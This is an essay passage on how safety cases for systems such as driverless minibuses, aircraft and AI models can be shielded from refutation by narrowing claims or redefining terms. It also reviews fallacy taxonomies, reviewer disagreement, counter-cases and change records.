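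Residual risks need similar care because, as Bloomfield and Rushby warn, many minor risks can add up to an unacceptable one. They grade residual risks as significant, minor or negligible. Suppose the minibuses' known hazards cause 0.7 injury collisions per million kilometres, and the company accepts eight doubts that could each add 0.05. Each looks small beside the limit of 1, but together they could raise the rate to 1.1.

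#### Confidence in a shrinking claim

Bloomfield and Rushby also derive an upper limit on the probability that the top-level claim is false:

P(claim false) ≤ P(gap in the reasoning) + P(misleading evidence) + P(faulty step)

The claim can be false only if the reasoning has a gap, the evidence is bad or a step is unsound. If these faults have probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the probability that the claim is false is at most their sum, 0.06, provided the engineers have identified all the doubts.

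This limit applies to the claim as written, so a company can improve it by claiming less. If the minibus company excludes rain from its claim, doubts about wet roads disappear from the calculation. A claim that rules out nothing cannot be false, so it would deserve complete confidence. When confidence rises between two versions of a safety case, a reviewer should check whether the evidence improved or the company narrowed the claim.

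Bloomfield and Rushby propose a useful safeguard against this. They want evaluators to finish with a "sentencing statement" that explains their decision, and one suggested heading is "what evidence would be capable of disproving" the case. If evaluators fill in that section before the buses start running, they can compare it with what the company says after a collision.

#### An excuse for the 737 MAX

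Bloomfield and Rushby's report also contains a possible alibi clause. They offer a statistical explanation of why aircraft certification has worked well, and acknowledge that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes seem to count against that explanation. They reply that Boeing followed neither the spirit nor the letter of the safety requirements, that the FAA's oversight was weak, and that their methods cannot work outside "a genuine safety culture".

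If a crash were the only sign of a bad safety culture, no crash could count against the methods. Here there was independent evidence, such as Boeing apparently never telling the FAA about the slow pilot reaction, so the reply is reasonable. The point about the letter of the requirements is weaker, because the NTSB found Boeing's assumptions about pilots consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. To make their condition testable, Bloomfield and Rushby would need to explain how to recognise a genuine safety culture before an accident.

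### Challenges in the Goal Structuring Notation

The Goal Structuring Notation is well established. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it. The notation has marks for challenges, a symbol for assumptions, and context notes, which usually hold the definitions and operating conditions.

The following table is an interpretation of where the four changes to the minibus claim would appear under each method.

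| Change to the minibus claim | Eliminative argumentation | Assurance 2.0 | Goal Structuring Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Collision" means one that the minibus caused | Wording of the claim and of the doubts that contradict it | Difference between the stored versions | Context note |
| Attendants take over within two seconds | Claim used to eliminate a doubt | Added assumption, with a note on the doubt | Assumption |
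| Journeys with damaged logs do not count | Doubt about the evidence | Doubt attached to the evidence, with a note | Changed evidence or context note |
| Rain is outside the claim | Wording of the claim | Doubt marked "out of scope" | Context note |

Changes are easiest to miss in context notes. The top-level claim that the minibus is acceptably safe can keep the same wording while someone edits the definition of "collision" in a note beside it. A diagram of the current argument does not include the old definition, so the reviewer needs the previous version too.

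Assumptions are easier to find, but a successful challenge to one may have less effect than it should. Suppose a reviewer shows that attendants are often late and marks the assumption about them as defeated. Under the notation's standard, the company can reply that its claim never covered late attendants. The reviewer should then ask what the company claims about the buses that are running.

### A taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments

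Reviewers can also check a safety argument against a list of common mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues first looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. The second was for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, which had to stay safe for ten million years. The third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the airspace of all members of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

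Two of the researchers read each argument separately and then agreed on which of their objections were valid. The published totals are enough to calculate how many objections both researchers found.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

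In the aircraft separation case, four premises supported the claim that the design of the crews' training was valid, but only one of them was about validity. The other three were about people having specified various parts of the training. In the whole-airspace study, both reviewers objected that the argument covered each region separately and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

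We cannot infer from these totals how common bad reasoning is in safety cases generally. The researchers chose the three cases from eight public ones because people without specialist knowledge could follow them, and the two airspace cases were preliminary. The researchers also judged only the arguments, so a system with many fallacies in its safety case may still have been safe.

#### Which immunizing moves it covers

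Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety arguments from five general lists of fallacies. Several overlap with immunizing moves, though this is an interpretation. A circular definition makes a claim trivially true, as when a company defines "safe" to mean that it has closed every hazard on its list. Equivocation and vagueness can let a company wait until after an accident to choose what a word means. Ignoring available counter-evidence means making a claim without addressing evidence that refutes it.

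But Greenwell and colleagues left out some of the closest matches. They excluded special pleading (asking for an exception without a good reason) because they thought it unlikely to appear in a safety argument. They excluded ad hominem attacks because they assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful deception. The second exclusion is too broad, because an engineer who sincerely believes that a critic is incompetent can still be wrong to ignore the criticism.

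They also left out some fallacies about refutations, because refutations seldom appear in safety cases. That makes sense for a list meant for checking finished arguments, but companies often answer adverse evidence elsewhere, as the Therac-25's maker did in its letters to hospitals. Reviewers looking for immunizing moves therefore have to read correspondence and meeting notes as well as the safety case. They also need to compare versions of the safety case, since a narrower definition of "collision" can be clear and consistent by itself and contain no fallacy.

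The list is also meant for use after accidents. Greenwell and colleagues reason that if an unanticipated event caused a failure, the safety case must have had a defect, because its estimate of total risk covered only anticipated events. This stops a company from defending its safety case by calling an accident unforeseeable. A company can still blame bad luck for an event it anticipated but considered very unlikely.

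### Evidence about reviewers

The two reviewers often noticed different problems. In the aircraft separation case, each found two examples of misleading or ambiguous language, but they had none in common. Much of the other disagreement arose because the argument repeated one bad inference 15 times. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. If we count that inference once, they found 15 different faults, and only one was on both lists.

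For the whole-airspace study, we can roughly estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. Reviewer A found half of the faults on reviewer B's list, four of eight. If A also found half of all the faults, A's ten would imply a total of about 20. Together the reviewers found 14, so they would have missed about six. This estimate assumes that every fault was equally easy to find and that one reviewer's success did not depend on the other's. Obvious faults are more likely to appear on both lists, so the true number missed was probably higher. The estimate also treats the reviewers' agreed judgment as correct, since there was no independent list of faults.

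Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether their taxonomy helps. Students and professional engineers would pick out the fallacious arguments from a set of safety arguments, and the researchers would compare their scores with a control group's. Their paper contains no results from these trials.

A trial for immunizing moves would need pairs of documents from before and after a change. Some pairs should contain honest revisions, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Suppose 14 of 20 reviewers with a change record detect a hidden redefinition, compared with 6 of 20 without one. If the record made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large in its favour would be about 0.013. That would be fairly good evidence that the record helps reviewers find redefinitions, provided they did not also reject more of the honest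 revisions.

Other evidence comes from people who use these methods. The software company BlackBerry QNX added eliminative argumentation to its Goal Structuring Notation diagrams. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* praises the result for shining "a harsh, cold light" into the corners of the argument. This is a company's opinion of its own process, so it is much weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

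Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people review safety arguments by hand and need expensive expertise to do it. The differences between Greenwell's reviewers are a reason to use at least two people, but a second reviewer adds to the expense.

### Looking for reasons the system is unsafe

Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, has a more basic objection to safety cases, which is that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Engineers already try to build safe systems, so she thinks safety specialists contribute more by trying to show that a system is unsafe. They can do this through hazard analysis, in which they start with possible accidents and look for ways the system could cause them.

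People who are looking for danger in a system would find many immunizing moves less tempting, because they have no safety claim to protect. They can still protect a claim that the system is dangerous, so their conclusions also need to be tested.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of the objection. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that confirmation bias is a valid concern, and they counter it with vigorous debate recorded as defeaters. BlackBerry QNX asks the engineer preparing the case to argue that the system is unsafe, so that the same bias helps to uncover problems. For AI, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends counter-cases and an explicit search for contrary evidence.

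A counter-case argues against the original claim and can be much shorter than a safety case. A safety argument usually needs all its subclaims to be true, so a critic can often refute it by showing that one is false. The critic can be an insider, but engineers who raise doubts about their own work may choose the ones they can already answer. OpenAI's rule that someone outside the training team must write a dissent report addresses this problem better than asking the team to criticise itself.

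#### Haddon-Cave's risk cases

After investigating the Nimrod fire, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He meant the new name to shift attention from proving that an aircraft was safe to finding out what might destroy it.

A new name would not do much by itself, since a company can write "the risk is tolerable, provided the attendant responds correctly" as easily as a safety claim. The other proposals would help more, because people are more likely to read a short document and notice when it changes. If the people who run the system write the document, they may also know which assumptions are unrealistic.

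Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. They criticise an influential proposal to review AI risk cases alongside safety cases, partly because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. That history is a weak objection to using both, because a regulator could still learn something by comparing the best argument for a system with the best argument against it.

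#### Safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues also find weaknesses in AI safety cases that would make them hard to review. In one example, the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reviewer can question the tests but cannot see why the developer thinks passing them rules out every new attack. Feakins and colleagues want developers to state that reasoning.

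Feakins and colleagues also question how researchers define harm. One framework covers catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. If so, a hundred smaller failures with the same cause would not contradict the safety claim. The limit is a form of built-in immunity, though it may be sensible for a study of catastrophes. A developer can keep it and still record the smaller failures as doubts about the argument.

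The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also criticizes safety cases. He thinks that writing them harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers should be collecting evidence about risks throughout development anyway. They accept that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a formality used to approve decisions people have already made. Their reply describes how safety cases ought to work, so Greenblatt can still doubt that AI developers will use them that way.

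### A change record for the minibus claim

A change record puts the old and new claims side by side so a reviewer does not have to search for the difference. The invented example below is for the company that stops its service in rain. All six collisions in rain happened on journeys that started in rain.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Old text, withdrawn on 1 March | On public roads in the town, at up to 40 km/h, by day and night, in any weather except snow and ice, the minibuses have at most 1 injury collision per million kilometres, provided the operator services the sensors on schedule and a remote supervisor is on duty. |
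| New text | The same, but only for journeys that start in dry weather. |
| Prompting evidence | 9 injury collisions in 3 million kilometres, 6 of them in the 1 million kilometres driven in rain. |
| Content lost | Collisions on journeys that start in rain no longer contradict the claim. The fleet had 6 per million kilometres on those journeys. |
| Old record under both texts | Old text: 9 collisions where a fleet at the limit averages 3 (probability of 9 or more: 0.004). New text: 3 where it averages 2 (probability of 3 or more: 0.32). |
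| Other changes considered | Excluding darkness, school hours or sharp bends. |
| Change in operation | No minibus starts a journey in rain. If rain begins during a journey, the minibus slows to 15 km/h and ends the journey at the next stop. |
| New test | The company withdraws the new claim if there are 7 or more injury collisions in the next 3 million kilometres. |

With the word "start" in the claim, a collision in a sudden shower still counts, so the company also has to answer for its plan for showers. If the claim covered only dry weather, the company could respond to a collision by arguing about when the rain began.

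A reviewer can check the entry on lost content by applying the old and new texts to each of the nine collisions. The entry should list any collision that counts under the old text but not under the new one. The reviewer can also ask for the results of the other changes the company considered, in case it tried several and kept the one that improved its safety record most.

The new test would probably detect a fleet whose collision rate in dry weather is as high as its old overall rate. But the old dry-weather rate was 1.5 per million kilometres, and a fleet with that true rate would have only about a 0.17 probability of reaching seven collisions. Even over 12 million kilometres, with a similar 5 per cent cut-off, the probability of detecting it would be only about 0.44. The company should therefore also set a limit on emergency stops that end within a metre of a person, which are frequent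 enough to reveal a problem sooner.
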